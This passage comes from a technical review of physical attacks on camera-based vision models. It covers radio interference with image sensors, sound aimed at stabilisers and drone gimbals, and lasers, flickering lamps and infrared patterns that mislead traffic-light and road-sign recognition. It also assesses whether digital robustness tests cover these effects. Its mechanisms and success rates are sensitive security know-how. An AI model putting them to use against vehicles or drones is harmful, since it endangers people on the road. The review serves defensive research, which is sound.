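| DETR | 0.307 → 0.284 | 0.745 → 0.702 | 0.724 → 0.657 |

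YOLOv8's precision rose under attack. Its precision and recall imply that it drew about a third fewer boxes than before, losing many correct detections but an even larger share of false ones.

The other two detectors lost little recall, 0.043 for DETR and 0.007 for Faster R-CNN. This is probably partly because they report objects so readily. Even without an attack, DETR drew more than two boxes for every real object, so an object could lose some confidence and still be reported. The gap with the YOLO models is narrower in average precision, which avoids this problem. The mAP50 fell by 0.039 for Faster R-CNN and 0.067 for DETR, compared with 0.113 to 0.148 for the YOLO models. DETR and Faster R-CNN still did better, but their design may not be the reason, because the YOLO models were all the smallest versions of their kind.

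Faster R-CNN was the most fragile detector in *GlitchHiker* but lost the least here. The bands and the stripes are different disturbances, and the measures also differ. *GlitchHiker* required an attacker to change only one or more boxes, and a detector that draws many doubtful boxes gives the attacker many chances to do so. Drawing many boxes also protects the detector's recall.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the signal acts before digitisation, but this is unconfirmed because they did not measure the voltages inside the sensor. If they are right, the CMOS cameras that Köhler and colleagues could not disturb were less typical than they seemed.

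Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, later found a related effect on an intact, unmodified phone. They produced coloured vertical lines in pictures from its front camera, with the source no more than three centimetres away. They attribute the lines to disturbed timing in the sensor's readout, but this too is an inference from how the pictures look.

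They displayed 50 faces on a laptop screen, filmed them with the phone, and tested seven face-matching systems. Their main measure was how often a system failed to recognise two images of the same person. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 0.1 per cent of strangers, the results were very uneven:

- Two specialised face models made no errors with or without the attack.
- Three others went from error rates of 5 to 6 per cent to about 8 per cent, a small rise next to a standard deviation of some 20 points.
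- A commercial product went from 0 to 22 per cent.
- DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, went from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend models trained with the ArcFace method, which both of the unaffected models used. One of the three slightly affected models also used it, and they suggest that that model was too small to benefit. With so few models, the training method is only one possible explanation. Their test compared frames within the same short clip, whereas a phone compares a new picture with a stored one, so the error rates may not match those of a real login.

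### Control, visibility and distance

| Attack | Control over the image | Appearance | Greatest distance reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD readout, Köhler and colleagues | Brightness of single pixels, but not their position in the frame | Faint noise or a readable pattern | 50 cm |
| CCD readout, Ren and colleagues | Shape, position, brightness and hue | A false object or text, often convincing | 1 m |
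| Row loss in CMOS, Jiang and colleagues | Position, width and number of stripes | Conspicuous purple stripes | Just over 30 cm |
| Rainbow bands in CMOS, Zhang and colleagues | Density of the bands | Translucent colours over the whole scene | About 5 cm, the only distance tested |
| Vertical lines in CMOS, Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Width and movement of the lines | Thin coloured lines | 3 cm |

The attacks that give the most control over the image work on CCD sensors, which are less common than CMOS sensors. Zhang and colleagues leave CCDs out of their simulation paper for this reason. A convincing false image is a concern for a laboratory with a CCD microscope. None of these studies injected a recognisable object into a CMOS image, so the maker of a car with CMOS cameras has to worry about stripes and bands instead. A detector may still report a person who isn't there, as it did in *GlitchHiker*,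 but the attacker has little control over what it reports.

Anybody watching a monitor would notice a purple stripe, but nobody may be watching in a car or an automatic scanner, so visibility matters less there. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe their lines as subtle to human observers, although they did not test this with viewers. An obvious stripe helps the defender when a detection program is used, because the program can look for lost rows or unusual colours.

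The reported distances depend on the test setup. Row loss at just over 30 centimetres required an exposed circuit board and a special antenna. With the standard laboratory setup, the attack reached about 8 centimetres on the open boards and between 1.5 and 7.5 centimetres on the five sealed products. Ren and colleagues also needed a special antenna to reach one metre, and ran their case studies at seven centimetres. Zhang and colleagues list signal strength and duration, along with distance, as factors that affect the damage, so there is no single safe distance for a camera. Shielding shortens the range but cannot fully enclose a camera, which needs an opening for light.

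Nearly all the vision model scores in these four later studies come from photographs of a screen in a laboratory. This makes the comparison between clean and disturbed pictures fair, because both have the same flaws. But a screen is flat and has a limited range of brightness, and the camera and the scene stay still. The view from a moving car changes from frame to frame, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find them in the next.

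In a few trials, the camera filmed real objects rather than a screen. Köhler and colleagues used a real cardboard box for their barcode test. Ren and colleagues attacked the cameras of two microscopes and placed a false cancer pattern in the image of a real kidney sample, but they did not report a diagnostic model's score for it. Jiang and colleagues fixed a small device to the back of a dashcam mounted in a vehicle. In the resulting pictures, Faster R-CNN missed cars, detected a nonexistent person and train, and mistook one car for a boat. Jiang and colleagues published these errors as examples and gave no success rate.

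## Sound that moves the camera or misleads its stabiliser

Radio waves corrupt the electrical signals that carry a picture, while sound acts earlier, on the camera's moving parts. Sound can spoil a picture by misleading the motion sensor that controls the stabiliser, or by shaking the lens or housing directly. Direct shaking can affect cameras that have no stabiliser.

### How a false movement becomes a real blur

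Stabilisers rely on gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. In phones and drones, these are chips that contain a microscopic mass on springs. When the device moves, the mass shifts, and the chip measures this electrically. The mass has a natural frequency at which small pushes build up into large movements. Sound at that frequency can make the mass move while the device lies still. Xiao and colleagues note that different types of motion sensor usually respond to different frequencies, so the attacker has to know which type the camera uses.

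The mass vibrates far faster than a hand shakes. But the chip reads its position only at intervals, so the readings can show a much slower movement, as the spokes of a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in the gyroscopes that steady a drone's camera.

Earlier researchers had used sound to crash a drone and to control an accelerometer's readings. In *Poltergeist*, Ji and colleagues followed the false reading further, through the stabiliser and into an object detector. They assume that the stabiliser makes a movement exactly opposite to the one reported. While the shutter is open, the image then slides across the sensor, and each pixel records an average:

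B = (X₀ + X₁ + … + Xₙ) ÷ (n + 1)

Here B is the blurred value, and X₀ to Xₙ are the sharp values that pass over the pixel during the exposure. For example, a row of pixels across the edge of a dark car might read 0, 0, 0, 210, 210, 210. If the image slides by two pixels, each pixel averages three values and the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 70, 140, 210, which turns the sharp edge into a gradual slope.

For a constant false acceleration a to one side, the image slides by

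f × a × T² ÷ (2u)

where f is the focal length, T the exposure time and u the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time therefore quadruples the blur. A false rotation smears the picture along arcs, and a false movement towards the scene smears it outwards from the centre.

### Hiding, creating and altering objects

Ji and colleagues first tried Photoshop's blur filters on pictures of roads. YOLO v3 detected one car with a confidence of 0.997. Slight horizontal blur lowered this to 0.919, and medium blur stopped the model from detecting the car at all. More surprisingly, slight blur made it report a person, with a confidence of 0.902, where it had previously found nothing. Other blurs made it label a car as a bus, a bottle or a person. Blur changes the outline, size and colour of whatever is in the picture, which sometimes makes it resemble something else to the model.

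The team then wrote a program to search for a suitable blur for each picture. It needed only the detector's boxes and confidence scores, and it favoured light blurs over heavy ones. They applied the simulated blur to 400 pictures from two collections of driving scenes and tested YOLO v3, v4 and v5, Faster R-CNN, and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

Hiding an object worked every time. The headline success rates were 87.9 per cent for creating an object and 95.1 per cent for altering one, averaged over the four detectors other than Apollo's. Both figures use a generous definition of success. A created object could be any of six kinds relevant to driving: a person, car, truck, bus, traffic light or stop sign. An alteration counted if one of these became something irrelevant to driving, or the reverse.

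Making a detector report one particular kind of object was much harder. The average success rate was 17 to 46 per cent for making it detect that object where there was none, and 17 to 34 per cent for making it mistake another object for that one, depending on the detector and the collection of pictures. Success also varied widely with the kind of object. In one collection, the attack made YOLO v5 detect a nonexistent car in 90.5 per cent of the pictures, but a stop sign in only 3.0 per cent.

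The perfect score for hiding is less impressive than it looks, because enough blur will hide any object. The experiments did not test random blur of the same strength, so they do not show how much the search contributed.

### The test in a moving car

For a physical test, the team mounted a Samsung S20 phone in a car and drove around a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. A loudspeaker in the car played the sound about ten centimetres from the phone. The team recorded one five-second video for each combination of scene and effect, and ran Faster R-CNN on the frames. The table gives each attack's goal and the percentage of frames in which it succeeded.

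| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person: 98.1 | Truck: 17.1 | Car into bus: 81.4 |
| City crossroads | Car: 100 | Bus: 75.7 | Car into boat: 54.4 |
| Tunnel | Car: 100 | Truck: 43.9 | Traffic light into person: 15.0 |
| Campus road | Car: 95.2 | Person: 37.9 | Car into person: 21.7 |
| Average | 98.3 | 43.7 | 43.1 |

The average success rates for creating and altering objects are about half the headline rates from the simulation, but the road test was stricter because each attack had to produce one named kind of object. Under that rule, simulated attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded about 38 to 41 per cent of the time at creating objects and 21 to 31 per cent at altering them. The real attacks did slightly better, perhaps because the goals suited the scenes, though the paper does not explain how the team chose those goals.

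The 1,800 frames are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Neighbouring frames of a video look much alike, so the test amounts to twelve trials, one for each cell above the averages. The results also include no undisturbed videos for comparison, and a detector can miss a car for ordinary reasons as the scene changes. This matters most for hiding, because such misses could be mistaken for successful attacks, but they could hardly explain why a car was labelled a boat in half the frames.

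The phone stabilised its pictures both in software and by moving the lens, so the test does not separate the effects of the two. In another experiment, the loudspeaker produced a chosen false gyroscope reading from more than a metre away, but the team did not measure the effect on object detection at that distance. They also did not attack the built-in cameras of a self-driving car. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not clear what products today are at risk".

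### Shaking the lens directly

Apple warns iPhone owners against mounting their phones on powerful motorcycles, because long exposure to strong engine vibration can degrade the stabiliser and autofocus. This damage is gradual, whereas an attack with sound only needs to cause temporary movement.

The best measurements of this movement come from research on eavesdropping. Long, Naghavi and colleagues (2023), in *Side Eye*, recovered information about speech from tiny distortions in phone videos. A phone's image sensor is fixed to its body, but the movable lens usually hangs on springs. If the whole camera moves sideways by a distance A, the image shifts across the sensor by

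(f ÷ d) × A

where f is the focal length and d the distance to the scene. If only the lens moves by A, the image shifts by

(1 + f ÷ d) × A

With a focal length of 5 millimetres and a scene 10 centimetres away, the shifts are 0.05A and 1.05A, so moving the lens alone has 21 times the effect of moving the whole camera. The ratio is larger for more distant scenes. In a test at 10 centimetres, sound shifted the image by about eight pixels when the lens was free, and by less than one when a magnet held it in place. A rolling shutter adds to the distortion, because the lens is in a slightly different position as each row is recorded.

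In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested whether such shaking can mislead an object detector. They used one webcam without a stabiliser to film 100 pictures from the COCO collection on a monitor. They filmed each picture for three seconds under a range of steady tones and in silence, then ran YOLO11 on the videos.

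Most tones made little difference, but in two narrow frequency bands the detection rate fell by nearly 10 per cent and the average confidence by more than 7 per cent. In the published examples, the detector missed a group of zebras, several bowls and a cup, and labelled part of a road and a traffic light as people. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues suspect that the cause is the webcam's autofocus lens, which is light and free to move. The magnet test in *Side Eye* makes this plausible, but nobody repeated the test on the webcam.

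The detection rate in this study is the share of the detector's boxes that have a confidence of at least 0.5, not recall. If a detector draws ten boxes, eight of which meet that threshold, and then loses one of the eight entirely, the rate falls only from 80 to 78 per cent, although an eighth of the confident detections have gone. A confident false detection raises the rate. The published figure could therefore understate or overstate the harm.

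Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that low-pitched sound is a greater threat than the ultrasound used in earlier attacks because it travels further through air and bends around obstacles. But they fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so vibration passed directly into it, and Long and colleagues point out that solid structures often carry much more sound energy than air does. The experiment shows that a shaking webcam confuses a detector to a modest degree, but not that a distant loudspeaker could shake the webcam that much. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues describe the wider reach as hypothetical. They also assert, without testing it, that adversarial training (training a model on deliberately altered images) does not help.

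### A drone that follows the wrong person

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that turns the camera to keep it steady. A false gyroscope reading makes the gimbal turn the camera away from where it was pointing. *Banshee* uses this to confuse a drone that is following a person or a vehicle.

A drone follows its target with a tracker, a program that finds the same object in each new frame. Some trackers predict where the object will be and choose the detection closest to that point. Others compare appearances, but only near the last known position or with a penalty for distance. Both kinds rely on the target moving only a little between frames.

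Suppose the target is 400 pixels from the left edge and moves 5 pixels to the right per frame, while another person stands at 480. The tracker predicts that its target will be at 405 in the next frame. If the camera turns enough to shift the whole view 80 pixels left, the target appears at 325 and the other person at 400. A tracker that matches people by position then follows the wrong person, because that person is closer to 405.

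Li and colleagues simulated the attack with five trackers and the measured responses of two commercial gimbals. The attack disturbed tracking in 93.6 per cent of trials. The tracker switched to the wrong object in 75.0 per cent of all trials and lost its target in the other 18.6 per cent. The switches are the stronger evidence, because bad weather can also make a tracker lose its target. Strong simulated wind alone disturbed SORT, a simple position-based tracker, in 75 per cent of trials. But it never made SORT switch for long, and the other trackers switched in at most 17.6 per cent of windy trials.

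More sophisticated trackers were no better at resisting the attack. DaSiamRPN, which is designed to ignore distracting objects, switched targets in 92.6 and 97.2 per cent of trials on the two gimbals, compared with 59.3 and 55.6 per cent for SORT. Li and colleagues think that such designs keep tracking some object when a simpler tracker would lose track altogether. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second reduced the attack's success rate, since the same turn moves the view less between frames.

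In real trials across eleven test conditions, the attack disturbed tracking an average of 95.5 per cent of the time and caused a switch an average of 79.1 per cent of the time. The drone was on a bench in ten of those conditions. In the other, it was flying and using its own tracking software, and the figures were 80 and 60 per cent.

The main threat model asks a great deal of the attacker:

- They have measured an identical gimbal beforehand.
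- They have attached a sound-producing device and a motion sensor to the drone, perhaps by posing as a maintenance technician.
- They can follow the positions of the drone and both objects in three dimensions throughout the attack.
- They control one of the two objects and can bring it within a few metres of the other, with nothing else nearby.

Half of the bench conditions used a loudspeaker about ten centimetres from the gimbal, and it worked about as well as the attached device. All the flying trials used the attached device, so an attack from the ground on a passing drone remains untested.

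### When every frame is accurate

*Banshee* relies on the camera's movement rather than on blur, which was slight in the simulations. Each frame can be a sharp, accurate picture of whatever the camera was pointing at, and the detector's boxes are correct. The error appears only when the tracker connects one frame with the next.

This makes sound hard to classify under a definition based on false sensor output. A pothole could blur a picture much as *Poltergeist* does, and a gust of wind could turn a drone's camera much as sound does. The rough check with a second camera helps only if that camera does not share the disturbed part. A second camera on the same gimbal or in the same shaking housing would move with the first.

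Measures such as recall and mAP can miss the harm completely because they score each frame separately. If a drone's detector finds both pedestrians in every frame, its recall is perfect even if the drone follows the wrong one. A test has to check whether the tracker gives each object the same identity over time.

The harm can also outlast the sound. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated acoustic blur on a few frames of pedestrian videos and tested trackers that carry information from frame to frame. In one example, the tracker still had not recovered the pedestrians' original identities fifteen frames later, although the images were clean again. The test was done entirely in software, and it represents a worst case because the researchers tuned the blur with full access to the tracker.

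Some systems use the motion sensor's readings directly, so sound can mislead them without changing the picture. Virtual-reality headsets, for example, combine camera images with motion readings to track the wearer's head position. *Siren Song* (2025) reports that sound aimed at the motion sensors altered the position estimates of ORB-SLAM3 and OpenVINS, two programs that combine data this way, though the attackers could not fully control the result.

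## Light aimed at the camera or timed to its shutter

Most of the attacks with radio waves and sound worked from a few centimetres away. Light works from much further away, and it enters through the lens, which every camera needs. The effects of light attacks range from ruining the image to making a model classify a red traffic light as green.

### Blinding the camera

The simplest attack is to shine a bright light into the lens. A full photodiode cannot record anything more about the scene, so the picture turns white wherever the beam is strong enough. Even a single-colour laser can do this, because each pixel's colour filter lets through some light of other colours. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sensor whose green pixels register about 60 per cent of the photons in green light, while its red and blue pixels register less than 10 per cent. A moderate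 green beam tints the picture green, but a much stronger one also fills the red and blue pixels and turns the picture white.

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) reported experiments on a camera and a LiDAR of the kinds used in cars. According to SC Magazine's coverage of Petit's talk, *Blackhat Europe 2015* (2015), even a small flash from cheap hardware could jam a windscreen-mounted camera.

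The camera's automatic settings can extend the effects of a beam to parts of the picture it did not reach. Exposure control responds to a bright light by shortening the exposure of the following frames, which darkens the rest of the picture. After the light goes off, the picture stays too dark until the exposure has adjusted again. A beam on one part of the picture can also upset the white balance, which shifts the colours elsewhere. Yan's team found that moving bands of light made a camera lose focus. Pasting a white patch onto a stored image reproduces none of these reactions.

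Blinding a camera gives the attacker little control and is easy to notice. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler and colleagues point out that a system can detect it from a sudden change in the picture or the exposure. In bright surroundings, the beam may obscure only one area of the picture and leave a faint tint on the rest. The tint has little effect on object detectors because they rely heavily on edges and other fine detail.

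### How flicker becomes stripes

A rolling shutter gives the attacker finer control, because each row collects light during a slightly later interval than the row above. Suppose each row starts one step after the row above and collects light for ten steps. A flash that lasts one step reaches only the ten or eleven rows collecting light at that moment and leaves a bright band there. Repeated flashes leave several bands. A person looking at the lamp sees the fast flicker as a steady glow.

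If each row collects light for a hundred steps instead, the same flash reaches about a hundred rows. Cameras lengthen the exposure in dim light, so the stripes widen and merge. Köhler's team therefore considers fine stripes impossible in dim light.

Researchers pointed a flickering laser at eight cameras while each filmed a printed picture of a busy crossroads. Stripes appeared in the footage from all seven cameras with a rolling shutter, including an iPhone and a Google Nest camera, but not in the footage from the one with a global shutter.

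To measure the effect on object detectors, the researchers recorded stripes with a surveillance camera in near darkness and laid them over frames from 75 driving and surveillance videos, producing about seven million altered frames. An object counted as hidden if the detector no longer drew a box that sufficiently overlapped the original one. The paper's summary figure is that the attack can hide up to 75 per cent of objects from SSD, a fast detector, but its detailed results show up to 90 per cent for SSD and 65 per cent for the slower Faster R-CNN. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same area, and small objects were affected most.

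The clean and altered frames here are identical except for the stripes, unlike the screen photographs in *GlitchHiker*. But the team combined two finished pictures, whereas in a real camera the laser's light combines with the scene's light before image signal processing. Steps such as tone mapping can therefore make the simulated images differ from real ones. The simulation also left out automatic exposure and focus, although the team found that most of the attacks did not trigger them.

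Stripes are harder to detect than blinding. In one comparison of successive frames, a threshold that raised no false alarms caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 per cent of the stripe attacks. However, the attacker could not synchronise the laser with the camera, so the stripes fell at unpredictable heights.

### Changing the colour of a traffic light

Yan's team tried to place a single stripe over a traffic light, using a green laser to make a red light look green and a red laser for the reverse. The attack works only if the software still detects the traffic light. A stripe that covered the whole traffic light hardly affected detection, but one that covered only part of it often made the detector miss it, probably because the stripe broke up the outline.

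The tests covered two traffic light recognition systems, Baidu's Apollo and a model written for a competition run by the dashcam company Nexar. The stationary tests used five cameras and a real traffic light with lamps half the usual diameter, in 120 arrangements for each colour. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on street photographs | 18.2 | 34.4 |
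| Real laser, average of five cameras | 20.5 | 45.0 |
| Real laser, most vulnerable camera | 30.0 | 86.3 |
| Laser at the roadside, moving car | 42.1 | 18.0 |

The most vulnerable camera has a sensor that the team believes Tesla used. In roughly a third of the stationary trials, the systems did not detect the traffic light. This is also a failure, but a car can still slow down if its map shows a light there.

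To fool a moving car, an attack must keep the stripe on the traffic light from frame to frame and the beam on a small lens. The team first studied these problems separately. With the laser fixed inside the car, 23 of 27 drives produced the wrong colour in consecutive frames, in the best cases for more than a second. In the second experiment, a researcher stood at the roadside 40 to 80 metres away and aimed the laser by hand at a car travelling at up to 20 kilometres an hour. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 drives, but the colour changed in only 25.

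Reading red as green is more dangerous than the opposite error. It was the rarer error in every stationary test but the more common one from the roadside, where it succeeded in 16 of 38 drives, compared with 9 of 50 for the opposite error. That difference is probably not due to chance, and the paper does not explain it. The roadside and stationary rates are not directly comparable because the last row of the table counts whole drives, but the reversal is a reason not to use stationary tests to predict which error a moving car will make.

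The stripe's vertical position also remained partly up to chance, because an attacker who matches the camera's frame rate can keep the stripe still but does not know when a frame begins. As a defence, Yan's team proposes exposing the rows in a random order, which would scatter the stripe across the picture.

### Flickering light on traffic signs

An attacker can also light an object with a flickering lamp, so that the flicker reflects into the camera and the lamp doesn't have to be aimed at the lens. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021) describes the limits of this method. Long exposures weaken the stripes that the flicker produces in the image, the stripes appear in the wrong place if the lamp isn't synchronised with the shutter, and the only patterns available are translucent stripes in a few colours.

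Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to road signs. With simplified letters, they write the value of a pixel in one colour as

I(u, v) = A(u, v) + B(u, v) × g(v)

where u is the pixel's column and v its row. A is the picture in ordinary light, and B is what the lamp would add if it stayed on at full brightness. The factor g(v) is the lamp's average brightness, from 0 to 1, while row v collects light. A white part of a sign might have A = 100 and B = 80. It then reads 140 in a row for which the lamp was on half the time, and 100 in a row for which it was off. Black paint reflects hardly any of the lamp's light, so it stays dark in every row. A laser shone into the lens has no such limit, because its light does not depend on what the scene reflects.

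One misread frame would achieve little, because driving software can combine results over time. Apollo, for example, does this for traffic lights over a 1.5-second window. If the label keeps changing, the software may detect a fault and hand control to the driver or stop the car. The attacker therefore needs the same wrong label in many consecutive frames.

The label changes for two reasons. The stripes roll up or down the picture if the lamp's pattern repeats slightly faster or slower than the camera takes frames. The sign also grows and moves within the picture as the car approaches, so a different part of the pattern falls on it.

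Guo's team built two versions of their attack, called GhostStripe. The first tracks the car from the roadside and adjusts the lamp to match. The second also detects when each frame begins, using a sensor that somebody must first attach to the camera's power cable. The team drove a car past a stop sign in daytime at about ten kilometres an hour:

- Without the timing adjustments, the classifier misread the sign in 54.5 per cent of frames, but the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4 per cent.
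- With roadside tracking, it misread 81.5 per cent of frames, and about half of all frames had the same wrong label.
- With the cable sensor as well, it read 83.2 per cent of frames as "priority road", the label the team had chosen.

These are averages for attacks designed with full access to the classifier. The paper's headline figures of 94 and 97 per cent come from the best runs. For attacks designed only by querying the classifier, the second and third averages were 73.4 and 82.4 per cent.

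The team trained its own small classifier network, so a production system might do better or worse. In a stationary test without the cable sensor, the query-only attack never changed the label of a yield sign, perhaps because the sign's inverted triangle is distinctive. Strong sunlight overpowers the lamp, and the attack system can follow only one car at a time.

### Infrared patterns

People can't see infrared light, whether or not it flickers. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that carmakers often leave out infrared-blocking filters because they add cost and make cameras less sensitive in the dark.

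Researchers projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs to make a classifier read a chosen wrong sign, such as a speed limit of 30 instead of 100. They also tried to cause any misreading and to hide signs from a detector. They tested ten patterns for each goal. All of them worked indoors, and 80 to 100 per cent worked outdoors. From a car moving at 10 or 30 kilometres an hour, the attack succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of frames, depending on the goal.

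The light on the sign averaged 1,000 lux in these conditions, which Zimmer's team describes as bright. Köhler's team gives about 400 lux for sunset and more than 30,000 lux for midday on a clear day, so the light in the physical tests was closer to sunset than to a clear midday.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning bar of infrared lights in front of a sign. If the exposure is long enough, the bar appears as a bright disc in the image, while a person sees only a nearly transparent fan. The researchers tested each of 12 models on a stop sign, a speed limit sign or both.

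At 5 metres, most of the models still recognised the stop sign in nearly every frame, but at 20 metres most of them misread it in every frame. Faster R-CNN, however, recognised the sign behind a full disc at every distance. A car that reads a sign correctly only at close range has little time to react, and a test at one short distance could miss this problem.

The team also drove towards a speed limit sign five times in an indoor car park, at no more than ten kilometres an hour. The share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 98 per cent across seven models. As a control, the team ran the fan with its lights off. The models then made almost no errors in most tests, so the fan itself was not the main cause. An infrared filter on the same type of sensor removed the effect completely.

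This attack needs a long exposure, so it does not work in bright daylight, while narrow rolling-shutter stripes need a short exposure and fail in the dark. Tests at only one brightness level will miss one of the two attacks.

### A changed scene or a misled sensor

Some of these attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary physical adversarial examples. Guo's team divides earlier attacks into those that change an object's appearance and those that exploit the camera's hardware. Their own attack has features of both, because the light falls on the sign and the stripes form in the sensor.

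The direction of the beam therefore doesn't reliably show whether an attack alters the scene or exploits the camera. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a paper on printed patches that fool traffic-light detectors, mentions an attack in which Bhupathiraju and colleagues pointed a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera. If the laser makes the traffic light glow in a different colour, every camera nearby should record the change, so the attack alters the scene. A flickering lamp shining on a road sign exploits the camera's shutter, because a global-shutter camera would not record the stripes that a rolling-shutter camera beside it does.

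Infrared patterns are harder to classify. If a carmaker leaves out the infrared filter so that the camera works better at night, the camera is meant to respond to infrared, and the pattern resembles a sticker that people cannot see. But the camera is also meant to record colours, and it falsely shows infrared light as red, purple or magenta. This distinction may have little effect on a vision model's output. When Kühr's team replaced the infrared lights with visible ones, a blue, cyan or magenta disc made the tested model misread a stop sign in every frame.

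It matters much more to the test designer, because an ordinary test image may not contain the effect at all. Rendering software that calculates each frame as a single instant produces no rolling-shutter stripes, however fast a lamp in the scene flickers. To produce them, it would have to calculate each row over that row's own exposure. A scene described only in red, green and blue contains no information about how a sign reflects infrared. A printed photograph is adequate for testing a laser aimed into the lens, as in the experiment with the crossroads, but it may not reflect infrared light as a real sign does.

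Software can imitate some of these effects, but it can misjudge how often an attack succeeds and which error it causes. Zimmer's team simulates infrared light by adding a fraction of each pixel's red value to all three of its colours, with a different fraction for each colour. In digital tests, the attack succeeded on every real infrared photograph but on only 88 to 94 per cent of the simulated ones, so the simulation made the classifier look slightly safer than it was. Kühr's simulation correctly identified positions where the disc would cause errors, but often failed to predict which wrong sign the model would output. Kühr's team attributes this mainly to reflections and white balance, which changed the sign's red in the real pictures.

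## What a test on digital adversarial examples proves

Many robustness scores come from tests on digital adversarial examples, in which a tester searches for small changes to a finished image that make the model err. A carmaker might infer from a good score that the model would also cope with the stripes, blur and false colours that injected signals cause. That inference needs two premises:

1. The model answers correctly for every image in the tested perturbation set.
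2. Every image that an injected signal can produce is in that set.

If both premises are true, the model resists injection. Let x = R(T(s, 0)) be the undisturbed image, B(x) the perturbation set around it, and J(s) the set of images R(T(s, a)) for every signal a that the attacker can send. The second premise is then that J(s) lies entirely inside B(x), written J(s) ⊆ B(x).

The first premise is doubtful. Nobody can check every image in the set, so a test usually shows only that a particular search found no error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later researchers found to be weaker than first reported. The second premise is the bigger problem, because it is usually false however good the search is.

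### A stripe that breaks the budget

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. When every value moves by the full budget, the total change (the square root of the summed squares) is

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

Now suppose an attack leaves a stripe 22 rows high, about a tenth of the picture, and changes each value in it by 60 levels. The stripe contains 22 × 224 × 3 = 14,784 values, so the total change is

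√14,784 × 60/255 ≈ 28.6

Each value in the stripe changes by 7.5 times the per-value budget. The total change is more than twice the largest total that budget allows, although nine tenths of the picture did not change. Testers who limit the total change directly often set a much lower limit. For example, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 1 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

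A change of 60 levels is not extreme. When a lost row turned the green leaf purple in the earlier example, each of its colour values changed by 80 levels. Even the least susceptible camera in *GhostShot* could be brightened by 41 levels. Blur can also cause large changes at a sharp edge, as when the two-pixel slide across the dark car changed one value by 140 levels. Gilmer's team similarly notes that people hardly notice when a whole picture shifts by one pixel, yet the shift counts as a large change under any of the standard budgets.

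The second premise holds for some signals and scenes. Losing a row does not change the image of a plain grey wall, and very weak interference with analogue readout may change each pixel value by less than 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. In those cases the digital test covers the injected image.

### Fine noise that no known signal can produce

The tested set also contains a vast number of images that the attacker cannot produce. Under a budget of 8 levels, each value can stay unchanged or move up or down by one to eight levels, which gives up to 17 settings. That allows up to 17^150,528 images, a number with about 185,000 digits. An attacker who can only make some of the 224 rows go missing has at most 2^224 combinations, a number with 68 digits.

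Demosaicing also limits what an injected signal can do. In a picture at the sensor's own resolution, the sensor measures only 50,176 of the 150,528 values, and the processor calculates the rest from neighbouring pixels. A signal that acts before this step therefore cannot set all three colours of every pixel independently, as a digital attacker can. The attacks on CCD readout come closest to this level of control because they can alter single pixels. But Köhler's team could not control where the pattern fell in the frame, and Ren's team could inject either greys or saturated colours, not any mixture.

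Neither set of images contains the other, so a model can pass the digital test and still fail on a stripe caused by an injected signal. A model that fails the digital test may fail only on images that no known signal could create.

Researchers who study malware detectors met this mismatch earlier. A detector turns a program into a list of numbers, and an attacker may find a change to the numbers that would fool it, yet be unable to write a working program that has those numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, prove two theorems about the gap:

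- An attack with a real object exists only if there is also a successful attack on the numbers, within the constraints that real objects impose.
- If such an attack on the numbers exists and the attacker can produce every allowed change to the numbers, an attack with a real object exists too.

The carmaker's inference that no digital attack means no injection attack follows from the first theorem only if the theorem's constraints describe what the attacker can really make. A budget of 8 levels does not describe signal injection, so finding no attack within that budget rules out very little.

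Pierazzi's team gives images as a case in which the attacker can change every pixel value independently. This is true for someone who edits the file, but an attacker who injects a signal is more like a malware writer and has to accept what Pierazzi's team calls side-effect features. These are unwanted changes that come with the intended one, and they can help the attack or spoil it. For example, a stripe meant to hide a truck runs across the full width of the picture and discolours everything else at that height.

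### The objection that every input is digital in the end

The model receives an injected image as a grid of numbers, like any other image. If x is the image without injection and x′ is the injected image, a digital attacker could have produced the same input by adding δ = x′ − x to the file. One might therefore conclude that injection is a special case of the digital adversarial example and needs no separate test.

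The observation is correct, but it helps only if the tested set includes that δ. A tester who knows nothing about the physics can guarantee this only by allowing every possible image, and no model can pass such a test. Given one photograph of a stop sign and another of a yield sign, the model would have to label every image as both. This contradiction arises well before the budget reaches 255, because 128 levels are enough to turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which would then need both labels.

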